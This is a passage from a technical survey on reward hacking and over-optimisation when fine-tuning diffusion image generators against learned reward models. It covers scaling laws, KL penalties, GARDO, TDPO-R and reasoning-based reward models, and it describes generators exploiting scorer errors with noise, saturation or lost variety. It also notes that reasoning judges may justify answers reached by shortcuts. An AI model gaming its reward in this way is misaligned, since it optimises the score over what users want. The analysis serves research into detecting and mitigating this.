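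Researchers call images altered in this way adversarial examples. Training a generator to produce them is harder than altering a single picture, because the same weights have to work for every prompt and seed. Clark and colleagues did this by rewarding a generator when a standard image classifier mistook its pictures of mice and other animals for cats. The generator mostly kept the animals' shapes and gave them cat-like textures. These changes were easy to see, so a generator trained this way does not necessarily learn to add invisible noise.

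In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) used ReFL to train Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward. The score rose quickly, but the images became crowded with detail and fine-grained noise. The noise fits the calculation above, though ImageReward may also overvalue detail.

Adding a second training objective doesn't necessarily prevent reward hacking. In *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined RG-LCM and Diff-Instruct++, which combine a reward gradient with distillation, where a fast generator learns to match a slower one. Published images from both methods had repeated text or objects in the background, and both methods collapsed when Luo and colleagues used HPS v2.1 as the reward. In Diff-Instruct++, the reward gradient was far larger than the distillation gradient,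 so distillation, which should have kept the images realistic, had little influence. Luo and colleagues instead penalised the distance between the new and original weights and varied the sampler's randomness during training. This prevented the collapse, but training on one reward still oversaturated the images.

### Gradients from a flattened reward

If an image owes its high score to a delicate pixel pattern, a slight change to the image should make the score drop sharply. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, use this idea to make a reward model harder to exploit without retraining it. Their method, RSA-FT, replaces the score with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of the image:

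r̃(x) = min r(x + δ) over all ‖δ‖ < ρ ≈ r(x − ρ·∇r/‖∇r‖)

Each update has four steps:

1. Generate an image and calculate the reward model's gradient.
2. Shift the image slightly in the direction that lowers the score fastest.
3. Temporarily shift the generator's weights in the same way.
4. Calculate the gradient with both shifts in place, and use it to update the original weights.

To test the idea, Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2 with DRaFT and tracked how far the score fell under a small shift. As this drop grew, other scorers rated the images lower, with a correlation of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. But measurements from a single training run can't establish the cause, because the drop could grow and the other ratings could fall over time for separate reasons.

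They then added RSA-FT to four gradient methods. AlignProp backpropagates through a random number of final steps, and DRTune calculates gradients at one in ten steps spread across the process. The supplement to *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the scores without and with RSA-FT, with HPS multiplied by 100:

| Method | HPS v2.1 (the proxy reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
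|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.13 → 0.19 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 → 32.02 | 20.35 → 21.53 | 0.03 → 0.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.79 → 0.93 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.84 → 0.90 |

RSA-FT raised the proxy reward, HPS, as well as the held-out scores, so it evidently made training more effective. These results don't show that it produces better images at the same HPS score. There was also little sign of reward hacking in the held-out scores without RSA-FT. All four methods beat the untrained generator on ImageReward, and only AlignProp had a lower PickScore. AlignProp gained by far the most from RSA-FT, but it had barely raised HPS beforehand and often backpropagates through many steps, so RSA-FT may have helped it mainly by stabilising the gradients over those steps.

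The shift is also tiny, because Kim and Sim set ρ, the limit on its overall length, to 0.01. A shift of that length, spread evenly over 786,432 pixel values, changes each by about 0.00001, a thousandth of the change in the example above. RSA-FT can therefore respond directly only to very fine structure in the reward.

Seventeen people compared images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. They preferred the RSA-FT versions 57% to 65% of the time for appearance and 57% to 68% for following the prompt. Kim and Sim acknowledge that this group is too small for firm conclusions. The gains were slight on the newer FLUX.1-dev, where ReFL's ImageReward score rose from 0.913 to 0.932.

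### A stopping point for each prompt

Ba and colleagues attribute much of the hacking to differences between prompts. Suppose the best acceptable image for one prompt can score 0.28, while another prompt allows 0.32. Pushing both towards 0.32 would force the first to gain its last 0.04 by exploiting errors. They write the usual training loss as

L = C − Σ wₖ·Rₖ(x)

where Rₖ are the rewards, wₖ their weights and C a target shared by all prompts. They argue that the shared target causes the hacking. But C is a constant and disappears from the gradient, so training would take exactly the same steps with any other value. The real difficulty is that this loss has no stopping point. It favours ever higher scores, even after an image has reached the best that its prompt allows.

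Their method, PG-OT, provides a stopping point:

1. Before training, generate 50 images per prompt and score them with CLIP, HPS and the team's own ICT and HP scorers.
2. Keep the Pareto frontier, which consists of the images that no other image beats on one score while at least equalling them on the rest.
3. During training, match the scores of weaker images to points on the frontier. Optimal transport finds the matching with the smallest total distance, and the generator learns to reduce that distance through DRaFT-K gradients from the last two denoising steps.
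4. Every 100 steps, have GPT-4o inspect the images for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, drop the reward model it holds responsible and return to an earlier checkpoint.
5. Once the remaining reward models seem stable, use better-scoring images from the current batch as targets.

In the main run, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o removed HPS at step 200 for oversaturation and vertical stripes, and CLIP at step 600 for pixelated texture. The fifth stage began at step 800 with only ICT and HP. The table shows how often each trained generator's image beat the untrained generator's on several scores at once. If training had no effect and the scores were independent, the values in the three columns would be about 25%, 6% and 6%.

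| Training method | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Weighted sum of all four | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Separate targets for each prompt, without transport | 28.3% | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| PG-OT | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

The third row tests the theory about prompts most directly. Separate targets alone did no better there than a weighted sum, so the matching and the later stages must account for much of the gain. The human comparisons are stronger evidence than the ICT and HP scores, because ICT and HP were also training rewards. Ten annotators judged images for 300 prompts and preferred PG-OT to the untrained generator 76% of the time, to training on HP alone 61%, and to the weighted sum 80%.

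It is less clear whether the method removed the right reward models. In one run, human experts attributed the hacking from step 200 onwards to HPS. Ba and colleagues publish average scores for one prompt during that run. Between steps 100 and 500, the HPS score fell from 0.256 to 0.224 and CLIP from 0.288 to 0.159, while ICT rose from 0.78 to 0.87 and HP rose slightly. Hacking a reward should raise its score, so these figures are at least as consistent with hacking of ICT or HP as with hacking of HPS.

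A stopping point limits how far training raises the reward score, but not how the generator reaches that score. An adversarial texture that raises an image's score to the stopping point satisfies the loss as well as a real improvement does.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues suggested that direct access to the reward model's gradient makes a training method more prone to reward hacking. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with several methods, using the same 1.5 million prompts, until each method's reward levelled off. Their reinforcement learning method was a clipped policy gradient similar to GRPO. They ranked five training methods by human raters' preferences.

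| Training method | ImageReward (the proxy reward) | Aesthetic score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 5.78 | – |
| ReFL | 1.29 | 5.85 | 4 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.82 | 5.65 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.85 | 5.92 | 1 |

ReFL's low rank is inconclusive because ReFL had raised the proxy reward much further. DRaFT-LV and reinforcement learning are fairer to compare because their proxy rewards were almost equal. People preferred the reinforcement learning images, and DRaFT-LV's aesthetic score fell below that of the untrained generator.

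However, the reinforcement learning run also included the ordinary pretraining loss, and the DRaFT-LV run did not. When Zhang and colleagues removed that loss, reinforcement learning also produced grainy, less realistic images. Its advantage may therefore come from the extra loss. A single comparison on a generator from 2022 is also only weak support for the claim.

*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many gradient and reinforcement learning methods estimate the same quantity, the adjustment to each denoising step that would raise the reward. Gradient methods calculate it from the reward model's gradient, while reinforcement learning estimates it by adding random noise and checking which noise led to high scores. With the same reward and the same penalty for drift, the two approaches have, in theory, the same target distribution of images, including any errors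 that the reward favours.

Gradient estimates that rely on a predicted image are heavily biased at the early, noisy steps, while reinforcement learning estimates become less precise at the late steps, where fine texture forms. Reinforcement learning may therefore be slower to produce pixel-level tricks, though the grainy images show that it still can.

Reward hacking also occurs in methods that don't use the reward model's gradient. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) reports that it has been repeatedly observed in reinforcement learning for diffusion models and identifies lost variety as one of its worst effects. *GARDO* (2025) describes extreme saturation and visual noise as common results of training on imperfect rewards. Training with and without the gradient can also produce the same visible symptoms. Clark and colleagues found that training on HPS v2 through its gradient made images more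 colourful and less photorealistic, much as GRPO did with the same reward.

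## How much optimisation an imperfect reward can bear

A flawed reward can improve a generator for a while, whether training uses its gradient or only its scores. Once training has removed the obvious faults, further gains in the score depend more on the reward model's errors. The generator also begins to make images unlike any the reward model learned from, whose scores are less reliable. The true reward levels off and may then fall.

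Researchers first measured this pattern in language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people's preference for the summaries fell further below the reward model's predictions as training went on. Eventually, the higher a summary scored, the less people tended to like it.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the true reward can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on where the errors lie.

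### A law from language models

Measuring the curve in detail would take more human ratings than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then trained a language model on the scores of one of the smaller reward models and tracked the score that the large model gave its answers, called the gold reward.

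Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward closely follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where log is the natural logarithm. The coefficient α sets how strongly the gold reward rises with distance, and β sets how quickly that rise fades. The peak is where the slope is zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so log d = α/β − 1

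With α = 1 and β = 0.3, for example, the gain peaks at about 3.1 near d = 10.3 (log d = 2.33). It falls back to zero when log d = α/β, near d = 28. That distance is always e, or about 2.7, times the distance at the peak.

The peak is fairly broad. Stopping optimisation at half the peak distance keeps 85% of the maximum gain, while stopping at twice the peak distance keeps 61%. If the law holds, a developer who doesn't know where the peak is should stop early rather than late.

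Larger reward models allow more optimisation. Gao and colleagues could use the same α for reward models of every size, so the better results from larger ones correspond to a smaller β. In the example, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 10.3 to 20.1 and raises the gain there from 3.1 to 5.0. The size of the language model being trained mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

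Random scoring errors can't explain the fall by themselves. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true reward keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly. The slope is

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy is real. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, so something else must have caused the decline, such as systematic errors or noise with unusually large extremes.

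Even for text, the law can't be right near d = 0, where it gives an infinite slope. Distances also don't carry over between methods. Best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, follows a different formula, R(d) = d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives only 5.9 nats, the unit of KL when logarithms are natural. Reinforcement learning needs much more KL than this method, both to improve the model and to over-optimise it.

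### How much more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across possible answers, K is the largest KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. So p measures how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another.

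The limit combines two arguments:

- **Divergence.** The original model chooses without knowing the true rewards, which follow a normal distribution. For any positive number t, the gain from moving K away from it is at most K/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t gives σ√(2K).
- **Data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the others, so the best possible policy picks the winner among those 2pM. The highest of N normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

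With p = 1 and K large enough not to matter, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 4.45σ and 5 million allow up to 5.68σ, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only about 28%. If each comparison is relevant to 1% of prompts, the increase is about 47%, because the smaller data set then covers so little.

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with log(pM). A smaller K wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The formula levels off and never falls because it describes the best possible policy, but a policy trained on a faulty proxy can do much worse.

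The dependence on M was tested with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 pairs of text answers that a 70-billion-parameter reward model had labelled. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and a curve in log M explained 99.0%. The test therefore hardly separates these two, but it clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. The proxies were used to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers or to give high-scoring answers more weight, not to train a policy. The recommended K may therefore be a poor guide for a GRPO run, where part of the drift can be unrelated to the reward.

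### The curve in image generators

Both groups tested their laws only on text, and there doesn't appear to be an equivalent fitted law for images. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) comes close by plotting reward against KL divergence for two generators trained with DRaFT. A KL coefficient of 10 gave good images from SDXL but broke the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, which did best at 0.1. One curve might therefore not fit both generators.

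Over-optimisation can also occur when the reward is used only to select images and the generator is unchanged. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025), searching too long for images with a high aesthetic score lowered their CLIP score, and vice versa. *Flash-BoN* (2026) reports that selecting images by their ImageReward score raised that score from 0.33 to about 1.22 within the first batch of candidates. The score then stayed flat for the rest of the search, and the selected images tended towards one narrow style whatever the prompt.

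Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 on a preference reward alone. After 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 updates, they used Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare its images with the untrained generator's. The reward kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then declined. Trained with their own Arena reward model, the generator won only 50.7% of comparisons at its best checkpoint (95% confidence interval 48.0% to 53.3%). Trained with PickScore, it won less than 50% at every checkpoint.

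Judging faithfulness and appearance separately helps to explain the decline. Images from both runs were judged less faithful to the prompt than the untrained generator's, and the gap grew with training. In the Arena run, the images still looked at least as good as the untrained generator's. Ban and colleagues conclude that a single score lets gains in beauty, which are easier to achieve, make up for missing content.

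The same experiment went worse on Ideogram 4, a generator that Arena users had rated well above FLUX.2. The best checkpoint trained with the Arena reward model won only 26.6% of its comparisons, and the best one trained with PickScore won 33.4%, even though these runs also included a reward for correct lettering. A stronger generator may have fewer faults for the reward to correct, so the peak would come earlier in training. But the two generators also had different training settings, so this is only one possible explanation.

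Ban and colleagues also varied the amount of data used to train the Arena reward model. They did this with their combined recipe, which adds checklist rewards to the preference reward. The table shows their results alongside Aouad and colleagues' limit, with p = 1 and K large enough not to affect the limit.

| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Limit on the gain | Win rate of trained FLUX.2 over the base model |
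|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.45σ | 0.537 |
| 100,000 | 4.94σ | 0.607 |
| 500,000 | 5.26σ | 0.611 |
| 5.6 million | 5.70σ | 0.642 |

More data helped at every step, and the returns diminished roughly as the text results would suggest. The first tenfold increase in data added 7 points to the win rate, and the next 56-fold increase added 3.5. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a win rate of 0.537 corresponds to a score gap of 0.15, and a win rate of 0.642 corresponds to a gap of 0.58. The score gap therefore nearly quadrupled while the limit rose by 28%, which is possible because a poor reward model can leave a run far below the limit.

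Four points from single training runs can't confirm a law, though. The 95% interval around 0.642 runs from 0.617 to 0.666, so the difference between 0.607 and 0.611 is too small to be meaningful. The results for smaller data sets also came from early checkpoints of one reward model, trained in batches of about 1,000 pairs. The first checkpoint came after only about ten updates, so the model had been trained only briefly as well as on little data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, repeating the same data four times did not improve the gold reward, which suggests that the amount of data mattered more than the number of updates, at least for text.

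The size of the reward model matters for images too. *RewardDance* (2025) trained two versions of the image generator Seedream using reward models of increasing size. Both versions made better images as the reward model grew, and the larger version improved more.

### Stopping early

Early stopping is the simplest protection, and the broad peak in Gao and colleagues' law suggests that the stopping point needn't be exact. But early stopping requires some measure of the true reward, because the peak can't be detected from the proxy alone. In older image experiments, researchers inspected samples by eye and stopped when the pictures began to deteriorate, which is hard to do for many long runs.

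A VLM can choose the stopping point automatically. Ban and colleagues in effect stopped early in every run, because they reported whichever of the five checkpoints Gemini rated best. They used the same prompts to choose the checkpoint and to report its win rate, which makes all their results look slightly better. On 791 other prompts, the preference-only Arena run won 52.7%, so choosing the checkpoint this way had not inflated its result much. Even with the best stopping point, training on preferences alone brought almost no improvement. Early stopping can avoid a decline, but it can't make up for a reward that leaves out part of what users want.

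### KL penalties

A KL penalty lets training continue but makes drift costly. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty gives each image x the probability

p*(x) = π_ref(x)·exp(R(x)/β) / Z

where π_ref(x) is its probability under the reference model, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce two images, and one scores 0.02 higher. With β = 0.01, the trained generator will produce that image e² ≈ 7.4 times as often, whether it is really better or the reward model has made a mistake. The penalty limits how much the generator can gain from errors, but it limits real improvements just as much.

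Gao and colleagues found no benefit from a KL penalty beyond that of stopping early. Runs with different penalties had the same gold reward once they had drifted equally far from the starting model. The penalised runs had higher proxy rewards at that distance, so the proxy overstated their quality more. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Liu and colleagues disagree, based on their Flow-GRPO experiments. They set the penalty weight β for each task (0.004 for GenEval and lettering, 0.001 for PickScore) to keep the divergence small and nearly constant. On the lettering task, accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.93 without the penalty and to 0.92 with it. Image quality, measured by DeQA, fell from 4.07 to 3.66 without the penalty but only to 4.06 with it. The penalised generator took longer to train, and it still hacked the reward on some prompts.

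The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Gao and colleagues compared runs that had drifted equally far, while Liu and colleagues compared runs with equal proxy rewards. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, too, a penalised run reached a given proxy reward with less drift, and once the gold reward has peaked, less drift means a higher gold reward. The proxies also differ, since correct lettering is valuable in itself and a flawed preference score is not, so a generator that learns to spell without losing image quality has improved. Plotting image quality against measured drift, with and without the penalty, would test the penalty's effect on images more directly.

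Other studies support modest penalties. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) trained a generator on GenEval and found that a KL penalty of 0.01 significantly improved most of the scores that training did not use. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained on several rewards at once and found that a penalty of 0.001 reduced early reward hacking without lowering any of the final rewards. *PRDP* (2024) compared its own method, which includes a penalty, with Black and colleagues' method without one, training both on the LAION aesthetic score. Black and colleagues' method made similar pictures for every prompt, while PRDP still followed the prompts. The two methods differ in other ways, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference in results.

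A penalty can also be too weak to matter. Ban and colleagues used a penalty of 0.0001 for FLUX.2, and quality still declined when they trained on preferences alone. Finding a good value takes a lot of compute. In the experiments with SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.4, each value required a separate run of 32 H100 GPU-hours.

Choosing the reference model is another difficulty. Most generators use classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence at each denoising step, and produce much weaker images without it. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) argues that a penalty based on the unguided reference model can pull training towards those weak images. Its method uses the guided model as the reference and adapts the penalty's initial strength to the reward, so that a strong penalty doesn't slow learning unnecessarily.

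### Resetting the critic in TDPO-R

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) looks for a cause of over-optimisation in the training algorithm. Its method, TDPO, adds a critic, a small network that learns to predict the final reward from each partly denoised image. TDPO uses the critic's output to adjust the final reward separately for each denoising step, and updates both the critic and the generator after each step.

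Some neurons in TDPO's critic were dormant, meaning that they produced no output. Earlier work on reinforcement learning had found that dormant neurons reduce a network's ability to learn, and that resetting them to random values helps. In TDPO, however, resetting the dormant neurons made over-optimisation worse, while resetting the active ones reduced it. The researchers suggest that the active neurons overfit to early training images and that the dormant ones limit over-optimisation. TDPO-R, the final version, therefore resets the active neurons at regular intervals.

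The TDPO-R experiments measured over-optimisation by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one scorer and evaluating it with another. At the same training reward, TDPO-R did better on the second scorer than Black and colleagues' method or AlignProp. With the aesthetic score for training and ImageReward for evaluation, TDPO-R also did better than TDPO with a KL penalty. In another comparison, Black and colleagues' method learned faster with 100 updates per round instead of 2, but it also over-optimised more.

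Two of the three tests paired HPS v2 with PickScore. Both are CLIP-based scorers trained on human choices, so they may share errors that the tests would miss. TDPO-R's remedy also doesn't carry over directly to GRPO or DiffusionNFT, which have no critic to reset.

### GARDO's selective penalty

An ordinary KL penalty applies to every image, including those that deserve their high scores. *GARDO* applies it only to images whose scores seem suspicious. It measures each image's uncertainty by taking the share of the batch that the image outscores on the proxy reward, then subtracting the average share it outscores on ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic score. An image that outscores 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 40% and 30% on the other two has an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. The penalty applies to the images with the highest uncertainty, about 10% of each batch.

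GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of updates. This keeps the penalty from growing until it blocks further learning, but it also removes the fixed limit on total drift, because the generator can move a little further from the original after every reset. Protection against reward hacking then depends much more on whether the two other scorers detect the suspicious images.

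The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. Diversity in the table is the average difference between images for the same prompt.

| Training | GenEval (the proxy reward) | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 0.73 | 15.60 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 0.79 | 15.91 |
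| The same, with an ordinary KL penalty of 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 0.97 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without its diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 0.90 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 0.95 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the GenEval score of unpenalised training and avoided most of the loss in HPSv3. The ordinary penalty gave better HPSv3 and ImageReward scores but a much lower GenEval score. The generator trained with the ordinary penalty had learned less of the task in the same number of steps, so the table doesn't show which method gives better images at an equal GenEval score. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) uses a fairer design, trying several KL coefficients for the baseline and comparing generators only when they have reached the same reward.

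HPSv3 is a more independent check than ImageReward, which GARDO uses to help decide which images to penalise. GARDO's images still scored below the untrained generator's on HPSv3, so some damage probably remained.

The third row also tests the "illusory advantage" explanation, which attributes reward hacking to the division by each group's standard deviation. Leaving out the division recovered more than half of the loss in ImageReward but only 6% of the loss in HPSv3. The division seems to worsen reward hacking without being its main cause, at least when the reward is based on object detection. The result might differ when the reward is a preference score whose values cluster more tightly.

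The drift that GARDO allows also has a benefit. In another experiment, the researchers trained a generator on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked it for ten. The untrained generator drew the right number 1% of the time. Training with an ordinary penalty of 0.04 raised this to 9%, training without a penalty to 28%, and GARDO to 38%. A strong penalty can evidently prevent a generator from learning abilities that the reference model lacks.

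### Rewards that protect variety

Over-optimisation often reduces variety before it visibly damages any single picture. *WTF?!* (2026) compared the same generator trained with reward weights of 10 and 40. The higher weight raised the HPS v2 score by 0.023 and lowered two measures of diversity by 0.022 and 0.013.

Even a perfectly accurate reward can make a generator collapse onto one kind of image. If a watercolour of a fox scores 0.81 and a photograph of one scores 0.80, a generator that maximises the average score should produce only watercolours. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) attributes this collapse to scoring each image on its own. Its method groups the images for a prompt into clusters of similar pictures and adds a bonus that depends on the size of each cluster, to encourage the generator to produce new kinds of image.

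*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) scores images as a set. For each desired kind of image, it takes the best score in the set, then adds up these best scores. Suppose the desired kinds are red and blue. One image scores 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue, another scores 0.1 and 0.9, and a purple one scores 0.5 for each. If each image is scored separately, all three total 1.0, so training favours none of them. Scored as a set, the red and blue images total 1.8, while two purple ones total 1.0. After training with seven colours, a batch contained a strong example of each. The method needs a list of the desired kinds in advance, which is easy to write for colours but much harder for an open-ended prompt.

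GARDO's diversity term measures how much each image differs from its nearest neighbour in the group and multiplies positive advantages by that distance. If two good images both have an advantage of 1.0 but distances of 0.05 and 0.40, their advantages become 0.05 and 0.40, so the near-duplicate has little effect on training. The term leaves negative advantages unchanged so that the generator isn't rewarded for images that are merely strange. But an unusual image that the reward model overrates also keeps more of its advantage than a common one would, and reward models are likely to be least reliable on unusual images.

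*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) changes the goal from maximising the reward to sampling in proportion to it. If one kind of image earns 0.8 and another 0.4, the first should appear twice as often as the second. The researchers trained a language model that rewrites prompts and left the image generator unchanged. The prompts and the resulting images became more varied while keeping their meaning.

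None of these methods corrects the reward model's scores. If the reward model overrates saturated colour, a batch can contain a strong example of each of the seven colours and still be oversaturated throughout.

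## How reasoning-based reward models work

Reasoning-based reward models aim to make scores more accurate, rather than only limiting how much a generator can exploit scoring errors. A vision-language model (VLM) writes an analysis of the image, usually one aspect at a time, before giving a score or preference. Some later designs use written analyses only to train the reward model, which then scores images without them.

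### Why reasoning might help

In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that long written reasoning, known as a chain of thought, makes a reward model significantly more reliable. They also hypothesize that a model trained to reason this way becomes more accurate when it answers immediately.

In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to reward hacking. They expect that high scores will be harder to get without visible evidence if the reward model must first justify a mark for each aspect of the image.

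A plausible explanation for this is that a VLM writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If the VLM writes that the prompt asks for four cups and the image shows three, the score that follows depends on that sentence as well as on the image. Vivid colours might still raise the score for appearance, but they shouldn't change how many cups the VLM counts.

Ordinary preference training can also damage a VLM's ability to read images. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired each image with one correct and one incorrect caption and checked which caption each model scored higher. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without any preference training, averaged 89.4% on tests of composition, position and counting. HPSv3, which started from the same VLM, averaged 76.5%, although it was ten points better at predicting human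 preferences. They attribute the loss to preference pairs that mix content with style and quality, so a model can predict the choice without checking the content. Training on written critiques could counteract this, because the model has to name what is in the image.

The case for reasoning assumes that the model's observations are true and that its score follows from them. A VLM that overlooks a sixth finger will describe the hand as natural, and that description will support the wrong score. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that multimodal models can write plausible reasoning and still reach their answer by a shortcut.

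### A critique of two images

In one published example, UnifiedReward-Think, a model trained by Wang, Li and colleagues, compares two images for a prompt about a boy eating ramen in a restaurant. It scores each image out of 10 on three aspects and adds up the scores.

| Aspect | Image 1 | Image 2 | Reason for the lower mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | 9 | 8 | The focus on the boy's face takes emphasis away from the restaurant |
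| Aesthetics | 8 | 7 | The focus on the face may distract, and the lighting is harsher |
| Authenticity | 9 | 7 | The face and the lighting make the scene less typical of a restaurant meal |
| Total | 26 | 22 | |

The arithmetic is right and supports the choice of image 1, but the marks for image 2 are less convincing. Image 2 loses points on all three aspects for the same reason, the close view of the boy's face, although the prompt doesn't rule out a close-up. Scoring each aspect separately therefore doesn't guarantee that the marks are independent. The model could have favoured image 1 overall and produced marks and reasons to fit. A developer can notice the repetition by reading the critique, but couldn't do so from two scores alone.

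### UnifiedReward-Think

Wang, Li and colleagues started from UnifiedReward, a VLM that gives scores or preferences with at most a short explanation. They trained it in three stages:

1. The model learned the format from about 5,000 comparisons of generated images, with reasoning written by GPT-4o. The researchers kept only reasoning that ended in the correct choice.
2. The model then wrote its own reasoning for about 100,000 further comparisons, which covered generated images and videos as well as text answers about images and videos. It trained again on the cases it got right, a technique called rejection sampling.
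3. The cases it got wrong went into GRPO. This is the algorithm described earlier for image generators, but here the reward model is the policy, and it writes eight analyses of each pair instead of making a group of images.

In the third stage, an analysis earns 1 point for having clearly marked reasoning and answer sections, and 1 point for giving the correct answer. Suppose all eight analyses have the right format but only two give the correct answer. The rewards are 2, 2 and six 1s, with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The two correct analyses get an advantage of 1.73, and the others get −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that pair.

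Neither reward checks the reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that a correct answer indirectly validates it, because the model has to add up its scores to reach the answer. But false observations can also lead to the correct answer, and GRPO then reinforces both. Human labels for some of the hardest pairs are probably arbitrary, and the model would learn to justify those labels too.

The table shows accuracy after each stage. GenAI-Bench contains pairs of generated images, and the figures leave out ties. VLRewardBench instead tests whether a model can choose the better of two text answers to a question about an image. In its hallucination part, answers may mention things the image doesn't show.

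| Model | GenAI-Bench, images | VLRewardBench, overall | VLRewardBench, hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 70.9% | 67.5% | 58.1% |
| After GRPO without reasoning | 71.3% | 69.0% | 59.1% |
| After stage 1 | 68.6% | 66.9% | 56.7% |
| After stage 2 | 72.0% | 72.1% | 64.9% |
| After stage 3 (UnifiedReward-Think) | 72.5% | 73.8% | 72.7% |
| UnifiedReward-Think, answering without reasoning | 71.9% | 73.1% | 70.5% |

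Learning to imitate GPT-4o's format made the model worse at first. Reinforcement learning (RL) on comparisons with known answers then improved it. *MJ1* (2026), which introduces another multimodal judge, similarly reports that RL works much better than imitation for training judges that reason.

The gain on generated images is small, from 70.9% to 72.5%. GenAI-Bench has 1,700 such pairs, so each accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about two points, though testing every model on the same pairs makes the differences somewhat more precise. The rise of almost 15 points on hallucinations is much more convincing. Detecting hallucinations means checking whether a sentence matches an image, which resembles checking an image against its prompt but involves little judgement of beauty or realism.

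The last row supports the second hypothesis. When the trained model skipped the reasoning, it kept 1.0 of the 1.6 points it had gained on generated images and 5.6 of the 6.3 points it had gained on VLRewardBench overall. Most of the benefit therefore came from the training, not from writing an analysis when judging.

In the second row, GRPO on answers alone helped much less, which is meant to show that reasoning was necessary in training. The comparison isn't quite even, because the full model also went through the first two stages, including supervised training on many more examples.

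UnifiedReward-Think can't declare a tie, because its training data contained no ties. If two images are equally good, it still has to pick one and justify the choice. The order of the images can affect such choices. *MJ1* largely removed this effect by adding a training reward for consistency.

### RationalRewards

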